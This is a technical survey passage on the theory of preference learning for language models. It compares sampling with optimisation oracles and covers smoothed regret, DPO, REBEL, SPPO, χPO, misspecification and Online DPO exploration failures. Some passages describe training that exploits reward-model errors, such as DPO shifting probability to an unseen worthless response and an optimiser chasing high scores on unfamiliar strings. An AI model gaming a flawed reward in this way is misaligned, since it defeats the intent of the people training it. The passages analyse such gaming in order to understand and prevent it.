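Greedy decoding and beam search are methods for choosing likely text from a language model, but neither is a reliable optimisation oracle because both can miss the most probable response. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a response of probability at most 0.18, while the most probable response starts with B and has probability 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial responses and would find the better response here, but it can still drop the start of the most probable response when that response's advantage appears only later.

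Even an exact search for the most probable response would solve a different problem. Under a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β), the most probable response maximises

⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩ + β log π_ref(y|x),

so the result also depends on how likely the base model was to write it. SpannerIGW needs the maximum of the first term alone, and it needs this for many different θ in each round, including directions that correspond to no model anyone has trained.

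The linear form is plausible, because a reward model usually ends in a linear layer on top of a network's internal features. But these features depend on the whole response through many nonlinear layers, which makes the score hard to maximise. Nobody can store the features of 10^1000 responses in advance, as one can for the entries in a document database. An exact optimiser could also be harmful in practice, because it would look for the highest score among strings unlike any the reward model saw in training.

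So decoding does not supply an optimisation oracle in general, but a language model can generate random samples with little compute. Foster and colleagues note that sampling and linear optimisation are equivalent, up to polynomial running time, when the set of feature vectors is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members. The features of a finite set of texts are separate points, and the equivalence fails for such sets in general.

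### A sampler and a smoothed benchmark

Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, assume no structure across actions and weaken the benchmark instead. Their starting point is a base distribution μ from which an algorithm can draw samples. For a language model the natural choice is π_ref. A policy is h-smoothed if it never gives a response more than 1/h times its probability under μ, and the benchmark for each prompt is

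Smooth_h(x) = the highest average reward of any h-smoothed policy.

This benchmark is the average reward of the best fraction h of samples from the base model μ, ranked by reward. For example, h = 0.01 means the best 1% of samples. Smoothed regret is the total shortfall from this benchmark over T rounds.

SmoothIGW, the algorithm that Zhu and Mineiro designed for this measure, needs only one sample per round. It fits a reward function r̂ to past labels and finds ŷ, the response with the highest fitted reward. It then draws a response y from μ and computes

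m(y) = 1 / (1 + hγ · (r̂(ŷ) − r̂(y))),

where a larger γ again means less exploration. With probability m(y) it plays y, and otherwise it plays ŷ. This is inverse gap weighting without the pass over all responses. No normalising sum is necessary, because all the probability that remains goes to ŷ.

The smoothed regret is at most √(4TR/h), where R is the amount by which the total squared prediction error of the fitted rewards exceeds that of the best function in the class. For a class of M functions, R is of order log M, so the regret grows as √(T/h) when the class is fixed. The corresponding bound for a finite list of N actions has N in place of 1/h, so 1/h acts as the effective number of actions. In one of Zhu and Mineiro's experiments, 54 of 10,025 cartoon captions shared the best rating. If an algorithm only has to find one of those 54, the effective number of actions is about 186.

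No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If μ is uniform over N actions and h = 1/N, an h-smoothed policy can put all its probability on the best action, so smoothed regret equals ordinary regret, and the known lower bound of order √(NT) applies. Without structure, many labels are needed. With h = 0.001, a million candidate functions and R = log M, reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes about 5.5 million labels.

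SmoothIGW still requires a search for ŷ. Zhu and Mineiro assume that the regression method can return it, and in their experiments with continuous actions they chose reward functions whose best action has an explicit formula. A reward model for text has no such formula. One could instead use best-of-n sampling, drawing 3/h samples and keeping the one with the highest fitted reward. That sample would be in the top h fraction by fitted reward 95% of the time, but the theorem assumes the exact maximum.

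Choosing h is also difficult, because nobody knows in advance how rare the good responses to a prompt are. Zhu and Mineiro handle this by running about log T copies of the algorithm with h = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while a master algorithm shifts rounds towards the copies that do well. With a standard setting of the master's learning rate, the bound grows like √T/h instead of √(T/h), which makes it about 32 times larger at h = 0.001.

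### How the smoothed benchmark compares with the KL-regularised one

Both benchmarks stop a policy from concentrating on responses that the base model almost never writes. The smoothed benchmark sets a fixed limit on the probability ratio, while the KL-regularised one applies a penalty that grows gradually. If μ = π_ref and 1/h is at least the coverage coefficient, then π\* is itself an h-smoothed policy, so the smoothed benchmark has an average reward at least as high as that of π\*. An algorithm with low smoothed regret at this h therefore gets almost as much reward as π\*, or more.

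The KL-regularised regret can still be high, because smoothed regret includes no penalty for distance from the base model. SmoothIGW may output the response ŷ in most rounds. If the base model gives ŷ a probability of 10^−50, which is plausible for a particular text of 200 tokens, outputting it every time has a KL penalty of β · log(10^50). With β = 0.1, this is about 11.5, far more than the maximum reward of 1.

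The table shows the average reward of each benchmark when good responses have reward 1 and all others have reward 0.

| Total base probability of good responses | Smoothed, h = 0.01 | Smoothed, h = 0.001 | KL-regularised optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.957 |
| 10^−6 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 10^−9 | 10^−7 | 10^−6 | 0.00002 |

The guarantees are possible because rare good responses no longer count in full. In the third row, an algorithm that never finds a good response has a smoothed regret of at most 0.001 per round at h = 0.001, so it satisfies the guarantee even though it receives no reward. This matters little for everyday requests, where many answers are acceptable, but for a difficult proof, finding the one-in-a-million response may be the whole purpose of training. The guarantee would also fail to support a safety argument that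 depends on having found every high-reward strategy.

Zhu and Mineiro describe a case where settling for the best smoothed policy is unnecessary. If rewards are linear and the one good action has features orthogonal to those of all the others, the best smoothed policy can be arbitrarily worse than that action. A specialised linear bandit algorithm could find the action with few labels because it would detect the unexplored direction. A natural next step is therefore to combine linear structure, which reduces the number of labels needed, with a sampler, which a language model already provides.

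### Counting samples as well as labels

Foster and colleagues analyse this combination. They consider policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β),

where θ = 0 gives the base model. If the true reward is ⟨θ\*, φ(x,y)⟩, then π_θ\* is the KL-regularised optimum. The algorithm knows neither φ nor π_ref in advance and learns about them through one of two sampling oracles:

- The weak oracle takes a prompt and returns a response from the base model, together with its features.
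- The strong oracle takes a prompt and any θ, and returns a response from π_θ, together with its features.

Compute is measured by the number of calls to the oracle. Any language model can act as the weak oracle. The strong oracle is harder to build because π_θ reweights whole responses, so the correct probability of the first token depends on a sum over every possible continuation. Foster and colleagues show that changing the model's token probabilities with linear weights at each position cannot reproduce π_θ in general.

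Their Theorem 2.1 gives a lower bound that holds even with the strong oracle. It concerns algorithms that work on every problem with the following properties: θ can be any vector of length at most 1, feature vectors also have length at most 1, rewards differ by at most 1, the coverage coefficient is at most C, and there are at most Y responses. Any such algorithm either needs at least Y/8 reward labels on some problem, or has a compute cost of at least a constant times

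min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }.

With Y = 10^1000, the first alternative is unusable. The term with d drops out when d is at least 1/β³, which leaves the smaller of the coverage coefficient and an exponential in 1/β. Some exponential limit has to appear, since the coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The exponent in the theorem is half as large, 1/(2β).

### The hidden response

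The proof uses a single prompt. One hidden response, y\*, has reward 1 and features θ\*, a vector of length 1 that the algorithm does not know. Every other response has reward 0 and a feature vector of zero. The base model produces y\* with probability p, where p is the larger of 1/C and exp(−1/(2β)), and one particular zero-reward response with probability 1 − p. It never produces any of the others.

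Until y\* appears, the samples carry no information about where to look, because the dull response has the same features and reward whatever θ\* is. The algorithm has three ways to proceed:

- It can request labels for responses picked from the list of Y names, which takes a number of labels proportional to Y.
- It can guess a θ and call the strong oracle, hoping that π_θ makes y\* common. If ⟨θ, θ\*⟩ is at most β, the guess raises the probability of y\* by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. In high dimensions almost all directions are nearly at right angles to θ\*, and at most a fraction exp(−β²d/2) of them exceed that overlap.
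- It can draw from the base model until y\* appears, which takes 1/p samples on average.

The following figures allow a coverage coefficient of up to a million.

| β | Base probability of y\* | Average draws needed | Features needed for the d term to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 148 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.000045 | 22,026 | 8,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 69,000 |

In all three rows the optimal policy produces y\* more than 99% of the time. The algorithm again needs extra samples but not extra labels, because it can recognise the dull response by its features and discard every copy unlabelled. At β = 0.1 the number of extra samples is modest. The lower bound becomes a serious problem when β is small, and β must be small for the optimal policy to make very rare responses common.

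An optimisation oracle would solve the same problem in two calls, one with a random θ and one with −θ. Since y\* is the only response with nonzero features, it scores highest under whichever of the two has a positive overlap with θ\*. Replacing an optimiser with a sampler can therefore increase the number of calls from two to a million, so a guarantee that assumes an optimiser does not bound the running time of a system that samples.

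The bound describes a worst case with only one prompt, and real training may be easier. Suppose a second, easier prompt shared the same θ\* and the base model often answered it well. The algorithm could learn θ\* from the easier prompt, and calling the strong oracle with θ\* would then produce y\* on the hard prompt almost every time. With only the weak oracle, it would still need about 1/p draws. Gradient training may transfer skill between prompts in a similar way, but the theorem does not measure how much.

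The other difference is that real language models reveal the log-probability of each response they write, while these oracles reveal only features. Foster and colleagues note that log-probabilities could carry extra information and make such lower bounds harder to prove, and they leave the question open. Within their framework, the bound is tight up to polynomial factors, because their algorithm SpannerSampling matches it using only the weak oracle. Under a standard complexity assumption, methods that explore only by sampling from policies of the form π_θ cannot keep both the number of labels and the running time low, even with the strong oracle.

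## Updating the model without summing over all responses

Sampling supplies candidate responses, but training must also change the probabilities that produce the next round's candidates. The exact update is a step of exponential weights. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, write it as

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η · r(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) · exp(η · r(x,y)).

This step maximises the average reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current model π_t. Starting from the base model, one step with η = 10 and ten steps with η = 1 both give the KL-regularised optimum for β = 0.1. After T exact steps, the average reward is within order 1/T of the best possible, and the number of responses affects that rate only through its logarithm. Exact steps are again hard to compute because they require the normalising sum Z(x) over all responses.

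### Estimating the sum from samples

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the sum as the expected value of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses from the base model, which suggests estimating it by averaging this quantity over a sample of those responses.

In the rare-response example with β = 0.1, the true sum is 23.0. A sample of 100 draws misses the good response 90% of the time, and then every term is 1, so the estimate is 1. If exactly one draw is good, the estimate is 221. The estimates are correct on average, but no sample of 100 draws can give a value near 23.

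Suppose an algorithm trains log(π/π_ref) towards r/β − log Z, where Z is a sum over all responses. For a response with zero reward, the true Z gives a target of −3.1, so the response's probability should fall by a factor of 23 from its value under π_ref. If Z is estimated as 1, the target is 0 and the probability should stay at its value under π_ref.

A typical relative error of δ requires about C/δ² draws, where C is the average of π\*/π_ref over responses from π\*. In the example, C is 915, slightly below the coverage coefficient of 957, so an error of 10% requires about 91,000 draws for a single prompt. At β = 1, large samples are unnecessary because the true sum is 1.002 and an estimate of 1 is almost right.

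### Cancelling the sum between two responses

DPO removes the sum by algebra, starting from the rearranged formula for the optimal policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Subtracting the equation for y₂ from the equation for y₁ therefore eliminates it:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log(π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

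The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference. Putting the right-hand side into its likelihood, with a trainable model π in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss for a comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

In the rare-response example, β log(π\*/π_ref) is 0.686 for the good response and −0.314 for a dull one. Both values are below the true reward by the same amount, β log Z = 0.314, so they differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

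Computing the loss requires only the probabilities of two responses under two models. A language model normalises over its vocabulary at each position, so the probabilities of whole responses automatically sum to one. Any such model is also the exact KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Fitting this implicit reward to the comparisons therefore replaces both reward modelling and the search for an optimal policy.

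### Regression on reward differences

A winner's label discards how much better the winner was. When a reward model supplies numerical scores, REBEL uses the difference between them. In each round it draws a response y from the current model and another, y′, from a base distribution μ, which can be the current model again or a fixed dataset. It then fits the next model by minimising the squared error

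( (1/η) · [log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] )².

The normalising sum cancels as it does in DPO. If the error were zero for every possible pair, the new model would be the exact exponential-weights update, but fitting a sample of pairs cannot ensure that. Gao and colleagues assume only that the mean squared error is at most ε on pairs from the distribution that generated the training data. They prove that, for a suitable η, at least one of the T models falls short of a comparison policy π\* in average reward by at most order

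√(1/T) + √(C · ε), where C is the largest value of π\*(y|x)/μ(y|x).

The term √(1/T) is the optimisation error, which remains even with perfect regression. The coverage term C multiplies the regression error because the training pairs come from π_t and μ, while π\* may favour responses that both rarely produce.

Suppose μ is the base model in the rare-response example, so C is 957. A useless fit that predicts a reward difference of zero for every pair is wrong only for the 0.2% of pairs with exactly one good response, so its mean squared error is only 0.002. But √(957 × 0.002) is about 1.4, which exceeds the maximum reward, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that term to 0.1 requires a mean squared error of about 0.00001. If rewards are linear in 10 features, the error shrinks roughly as 10 divided by the number of pairs, so each round needs about a million scored pairs, ignoring constants.

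That number is large, but it does not grow with the number of responses. An earlier analysis of a related method used uniformly sampled actions, and the amount of data required was polynomial in the number of actions. REBEL avoids this dependence by drawing at least one response in each pair from the current model.

Gao and colleagues also tried pairing the best of five samples with the worst of five, which widens the reward gap. Their theory allows this but adds another coverage factor, the largest ratio between the current model's probability of a response and its probability under worst-of-five sampling. Worst-of-five sampling gives a good response only if all five draws are good, so if each draw is good with probability 0.001, this factor is 10^12.

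In the main summarisation experiment with REBEL, both responses came from the current model. GPT-4 preferred summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL to human-written ones 70% of the time, compared with 67% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and 54% for offline DPO. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, REBEL and PPO were almost equal, at 78.1% and 77.6%.

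### Self-play when there is no reward

If preferences form cycles, there is no reward to put in the exponent. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents SPPO, which approximates the exponential weights update with win rates in place of rewards. A response's win rate is the probability that it beats a random response from the current model. If every update is exact and η is of order 1/√T, the average of the T models comes within order 1/√T of a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time.

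SPPO approximates the normalising sum instead of cancelling it. It draws K responses to a prompt, uses a preference model to compare them with one another, and trains

log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) towards η · (win rate of y in the pool − 1/2).

The update replaces log Z with η/2, which introduces little error when η is small. A model wins exactly half of its comparisons against itself, so the win rates of its own responses average 1/2. Jensen's and Hoeffding's inequalities then place log Z between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. The error is at most 0.00125 at η = 0.1, but at η = 10 the bound is 12.5, which is too large to be useful.

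Giving each response its own target also avoids a weakness of pairwise losses. DPO controls only the gap between the winning and losing responses, so the probabilities of both can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. SPPO trains the model to raise the winner's probability. It improved a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 11 points, to 28.5%, using a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters.

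*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) approximates the same kind of update but compares responses in pairs so that the sum cancels. Its theoretical guarantee is for a loss that matches predicted differences in win rate to the true ones. As Wu, Sun and colleagues point out, the practical version used the DPO loss instead, so the guarantee does not directly cover the model trained in the experiments.

Each self-play step stays close to the previous model, but many small steps can move the policy far from the base model. *RSPO* (2025) adds a penalty that pulls the policy back towards the reference model, because a small preference model may be inaccurate on the responses the policy produces after it has moved away.

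### What policy gradients avoid and what they lose

Policy-gradient methods do not use the formula for the optimum, so they never need its normalising sum. They move the model's parameters θ in the direction that raises the KL-regularised reward fastest, which is the average, over responses y from the current model, of

[r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − b(x)] · ∇ log π_θ(y|x).

Samples from the current model are enough to estimate this average. The baseline b(x) can be any number that does not depend on the response, because it changes the noise in the estimate but not its expected value. According to Wu, Sun and colleagues, the best choice is β times the logarithm of the normalising sum. With this choice, the bracket is zero for every response at the optimum. A poor estimate of the sum would ruin a regression target, but here it only adds noise.

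Gradient steps avoid the sum over all responses but improve the model more slowly than exponential-weights steps. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of the good response, and ignore the KL penalty. An exponential-weights step with η = 1 raises the log-odds by 1 whatever the current probability p is, so the good response goes from 0.1% to 50% in seven steps. A gradient step of size 1 raises the log-odds by p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 at the start, so the same increase takes about 1,000 steps even with exact gradients.

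The natural policy gradient corrects for this by dividing by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a parameter change affects the model's probabilities. In this example the Fisher information is also p(1 − p), so dividing by it gives exactly the exponential-weights step. The method converges at a rate of order 1/T in settings where theorists can analyse it. But for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix with about 8 × 10^18 entries.

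PPO uses clipping instead of a KL penalty. Once the probability of a sampled response has changed by more than a fixed proportion, that response stops contributing to the gradient. Gao and colleagues argue that this does not guarantee that the new model stays close to the old one, because the response's probability can still change even then. Clipping also uses the same range for every response, whereas a KL penalty allows large changes on some responses if the total change is small. PPO therefore lacks the regret bound of exponential weights, although it performs well in practice.

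### A good fit on the wrong responses

All these methods learn from the responses they sample, and a small loss on those responses may be no evidence of a small loss on the others. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct an example with four responses and two possible reward functions. The functions agree on responses A and D, but one gives reward 1 to B and 0 to C, while the other does the reverse. With 1,000 comparisons of pairs from the base model, there is about a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. If neither appears, both functions fit the data equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one.

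The table shows what happens in that case with β = 0.05.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Fitted reward | Probability after DPO | Probability after χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | over 99% |
| B | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| C | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| D | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

DPO moves almost all the probability to C, a worthless response that no annotator saw. The average reward falls from 0.25 under the base model to 0.02. The probabilities of A and D also fall, so every response in the dataset becomes less likely, whether annotators preferred it or not.

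χPO, the correction that Huang and colleagues propose, changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses

z + log z.

It also clips the difference between the two responses to a fixed range. The extra z corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of π/π_ref over responses from π. When a reward model fitted to base-model samples is applied to another policy, its average error can grow by a factor of roughly the square root of that average, so the penalty rises with the possible error. The logarithm remains because it keeps every probability positive, and the normalising term cancels only under that condition.

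For a class of M policies and n comparisons, χPO falls short of a comparison policy by at most order √(C · log M / n), times factors for the range of rewards. C is now the average ratio under that comparison policy, which is 2 for the policy that always answers A and 2,000 for the one that always answers B. The theorem thus guarantees a result nearly as good as always answering A from a moderate dataset. Unlike guarantees for DPO, it does not require good data on every policy that training might consider. It does require that the class contain the optimum for the new penalty and that the implicit rewards be bounded, and the best β depends on a coverage value that is unknown in advance.

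Huang and colleagues tested both losses on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO helps most when weak regularisation or long training leads DPO to exploit errors in its implicit reward.

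χPO protects a model from responses that the data does not cover, but it does not find out which of them are good. Even when a rare response is good, the chi-squared penalty can keep its probability low, because it limits the ratio π/π_ref to about 1 + R_max/β, instead of exp(R_max/β). In the rare-response example with β = 0.1, the optimum under the new penalty gives the good response a probability of 0.9%, compared with 96% under the KL penalty alone. Reaching 96% would require β to be about 0.001.

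The repair is also weaker for general preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can then rely on good coverage of the equilibrium policy alone, however large the dataset, because judging an equilibrium also requires knowing how well other policies do against it. Their self-play version of χPO needs the data to cover a near-best reply to each policy. For online learning, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that regret can grow as slowly as a power of log T with any strongly convex penalty, not only KL. Its algorithm still computes the exact equilibrium of the estimated game in each round.

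### When the optimum is outside the class

If no setting of the model's parameters represents the optimal policy, training cannot find it even with unlimited data. This problem, called misspecification, can occur even when a reward model of the same size represents the reward perfectly. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the optimal policy's token probabilities depend on every possible continuation. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that policies are more prone to misspecification than reward models of the same size.

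The analysis compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model and then finds the policy that maximises KL-regularised reward within the policy class. The results assume unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| True reward in the reward class? | Optimal policy in the policy class? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not |
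| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may not |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes are equivalent, otherwise either can win |

A small example shows how DPO can lose in the second row. Alongside the rare good response are two common ones with rewards 0.1 and 0, each with a base probability of about 0.5, and β is still 0.1. Suppose the class contains only two policies, G and H. G is optimal for a reward that is right about the good response but treats the common ones as equal. H is optimal for a reward that is right about the common ones but gives the good response 0. The KL-regularised reward is 0.316 for G and 0.063 for H, so RLHF with the true reward picks G. DPO picks H because H's expected loss is only 0.0002 above the lowest possible value, while G's is 0.0006 above it. H has the lower loss because half of all pairs compare the two common responses and only 0.2% contain the good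 one.

Limited data can also favour RLHF over DPO. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its squared error after n comparisons is at most of order √(k log d / n). In DPO, the policy must also account for the value of possible continuations. This hides the sparsity, and the error is at least of order d/n. With d = 4,096, k = 10 and n = 20,000, these rates are about 0.06 for the reward model and 0.20 for DPO, ignoring constants. The rates cross at around 200,000 comparisons, and beyond that the bounds no longer prove an advantage for RLHF.

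Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model matched the predicted pattern. DPO performed worse than RLHF when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and better when the reward model was restricted. These models are small, and a developer cannot easily tell which row of the table applies to a larger system.

Some guarantees allow for misspecification. The regret bound of Hong and colleagues includes a term for it, but that term depends on the largest error of the best candidate reward over all prompts and responses. No sample of responses can show that this maximum is small.

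Collecting new comparisons during training changes which responses the model must fit accurately. Shi and colleagues prove that when the reward and policy classes are equivalent and both misspecified, online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and RLHF on some problems. When only the policy class is misspecified, online DPO can still do worse than RLHF on some problems, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its gradient follow the true objective.

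## Asking for feedback only on what the current model writes

The simplest way to collect new comparisons is to label what the current model writes. Online DPO does this by running the usual online RLHF loop with the DPO loss. It fits the model to all comparisons so far, draws two responses from the model, has an annotator label the better one, and refits.

A variant called Iterative DPO collects a large batch from each model before refitting. Xie and colleagues call this approach passive exploration, because nothing in the loop steers the model towards informative responses.

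Collecting data this way takes little compute. Each round draws two samples and collects one label, with no search or sum over all responses, so the total number of samples is only twice the number of labels. The drawback is that each round uses a label even when it draws another pair of uninformative responses.

### A failure with only two responses

Xie and colleagues prove that Online DPO can fail even when a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a dull one with reward 1/2. The base model writes the good one with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)), which is 0.0019 at β = 0.02. The policy class contains only the base model and the KL-regularised optimum, which at this β writes the good response more than 99.99% of the time.

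In most rounds, both samples are the dull response. The annotator then compares a text with itself, and the DPO loss is log 2 for both policies. The data cannot distinguish them, so the base model remains a valid solution and may generate the next pair too. Gradient training would also leave the model unchanged, because the two terms in the loss cancel. The probability that T rounds produce no good response is (1 − p)^(2T), or about 37% when T = 1/(2p).

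The theorem applies to every β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087. For each such β, there is a base model for which, with constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for up to ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This bound is about 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The true shortfall at β = 0.02 is about 0.37, three times the guaranteed minimum of 1/8.

The exponential comes from the choice of base model. Moving all the probability to a response with base probability p incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/p), which is exactly 1/8 here, while the reward rises by almost 1/2. With a smaller β, the good response can therefore be rarer and still be worth finding. The first good response takes about 1/(2p) rounds to appear on average, so lowering β while keeping the base model fixed would not lengthen the wait.

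This failure occurs with only two possible responses, so a long list of responses does not cause it. An algorithm that compared the two responses in every round could identify the better policy with 95% confidence after about 180 labels, whatever the value of β. The coverability coefficient reflects this difference. It is the largest ratio of any policy's probability of a response to that response's probability under the best possible sampling distribution. Here it is at most 2, because sampling can draw each response half the time. The coverage coefficient, which uses the base model as the sampling distribution, is about 518 at β = 0.02 and 268,000 at β = 0.01.

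The example leaves out generalisation. A real model rarely writes the same text twice, but training on a comparison between two mediocre answers changes its parameters, which may raise or lower the probability of a good answer it has never written. Training on other prompts can have the same effect.

### Logarithmic regret from greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that greedy sampling is enough. Greedy sampling here means using the policy that would be optimal if the current reward estimate were correct, with no bonus for uncertainty. This policy is still random because the KL penalty keeps some probability on every response that the base model can write. Their algorithm draws one response from the greedy policy and the other from the base model.

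The benchmark is the KL-regularised optimum. The theorem assumes M candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, one of which is the true reward. It also assumes that the algorithm finds the best-fitting candidate and computes its optimal policy exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most

4η · exp(2η + 1) · d · log(MT/δ),

where η = 1/β and d is the eluder dimension.

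The regret is logarithmic in T because the regret in each round is at most η times an average squared error in the estimated reward differences. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t, so they add up to about log T. Without the KL penalty, the regret in each round would be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks as 1/√t and adds up to √T. In the rare-response example with β = 0.1, reducing the error in the good response's reward from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the regret per round from 0.026 to 0.004.

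The exponential factor arises because the data come from one policy while the error matters under another. Every candidate policy gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(η) of the base model's. Two candidates can therefore differ by up to a factor of exp(2η), and the average squared error can grow by as much from one to the other. For general preferences, where the benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, the regret is also logarithmic in T, but the factor grows like exp(9η).

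Wu and colleagues leave open whether these factors are necessary. The two-response example implies that some exponential factor is necessary, because their algorithm starts from the same base model and would sample the same uninformative pairs. If ties leave the model unchanged, the algorithm has about a 37% chance of losing at least 1/8 in every one of ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds. A bound that holds with 95% confidence must therefore allow for these losses. The necessary exponent, 1/(8β), is still much smaller than the proven one, 2/β.

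Deliberate exploration avoids the exponential when there are few possible responses. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) considers K responses that share no features. The best possible regret is about √(KT) until T exceeds η²K, and about ηK · log(T/(η²K)) after that. An optimistic algorithm, KL-UCB, matches both rates up to logarithmic factors. With two responses and β = 0.01, the logarithmic rate begins at about 20,000 rounds. But the bounds grow with K, so they give no useful guarantee for 10^1000 unrelated responses.

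*When Greedy Sampling Explores* reports a similar dependence on β. When regularisation is strong enough, the policy keeps much of the base model's randomness, so greedy sampling has regret bounded by a power of log T, and the bound does not explicitly include the eluder dimension. As β falls, the policy concentrates on fewer responses, and adding exploration can give a better guarantee.

### Bounded regret on the top-ranked response

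*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) sets out the conditions under which greedy sampling has a bounded expected total loss on the top-ranked response. The class of candidate rewards must contain the true reward and be compact, meaning that finitely many candidates can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. The fit must be exact. Under every candidate reward, the best response must beat, by a fixed margin, every other response the base model can write.

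The margin condition is hard to satisfy for text, because removing a comma from the best answer barely changes its reward. Kang suggests reading the condition as requiring candidate responses to differ clearly in quality.

The theorem also covers Online DPO, because fitting a reward model and fitting the policy directly produce the same policies when the reward and policy classes match and the fits are exact. The loop can therefore skip the normalising sum and keep the guarantee. The equivalence does not extend to approximate gradient training.

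The bound contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest distance between any candidate reward and its average under the base model. With B = 1/2, this factor is about 55 at β = 1 and 2 × 10^17 at β = 0.1. Kang's bound for comparisons drawn from the base model has no such factor, so the theory does not explain why collecting data online should help.

A bounded total can still be very large. Suppose the base model writes the good response 10% of the time and the dull one otherwise. The class contains the true reward function, which gives the good response 1 and the dull one 1/2, and a rival that differs only in giving the good response 0. If the first pair contains both responses, the dull one wins with probability 38%, and if it wins, the rival fits the data better. At β = 0.02, the greedy policy for the rival writes the good response with probability 1.5 × 10^−12.

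The wait for the next informative pair depends on where the second response comes from. In Online DPO and in Kang's loop, both responses come from the current model, so the wait is about 3 × 10^11 rounds, with a loss of 1/2 in each. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the second response comes from the base model, and the wait is about 10 rounds. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current model can cause such failures even when the base model has good coverage. The basic form of XPO, the remedy they propose, also draws one response from the base model.

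### Learning after the first discovery

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that lower bounds like the one from Xie and colleagues do not describe how quickly the error falls once the good response has appeared. Sampling from the current model is an advantage in that phase. In the rare-response example with β = 0.1, only 2 in 1,000 pairs from the base model contain both a good and a dull response. Once the algorithm estimates the good response's reward as 0.8, the model writes it 75% of the time, and about 375 in 1,000 pairs contain both.

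The theorem covers policies that are linear in known features. It assumes that this class contains the optimal policy and that the optimal policy's responses vary in every feature direction. Each batch must be larger than a coverage threshold C, which reflects how well the policies the loop may produce cover the features of the optimal policy. C can be as large as exp(2R), where R bounds the length of the optimal policy's weight vector and typically grows like 1/β. Above the threshold, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until the batch size limits further progress.

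When C is the main factor, Online DPO needs about C · log(R/ε) comparisons to reduce the error in the weights to ε, while any method that samples only from the base model needs at least about C/ε² in the worst case. With C = 100,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, these come to 460,000 and 10 million comparisons, ignoring constants. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more data early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision.

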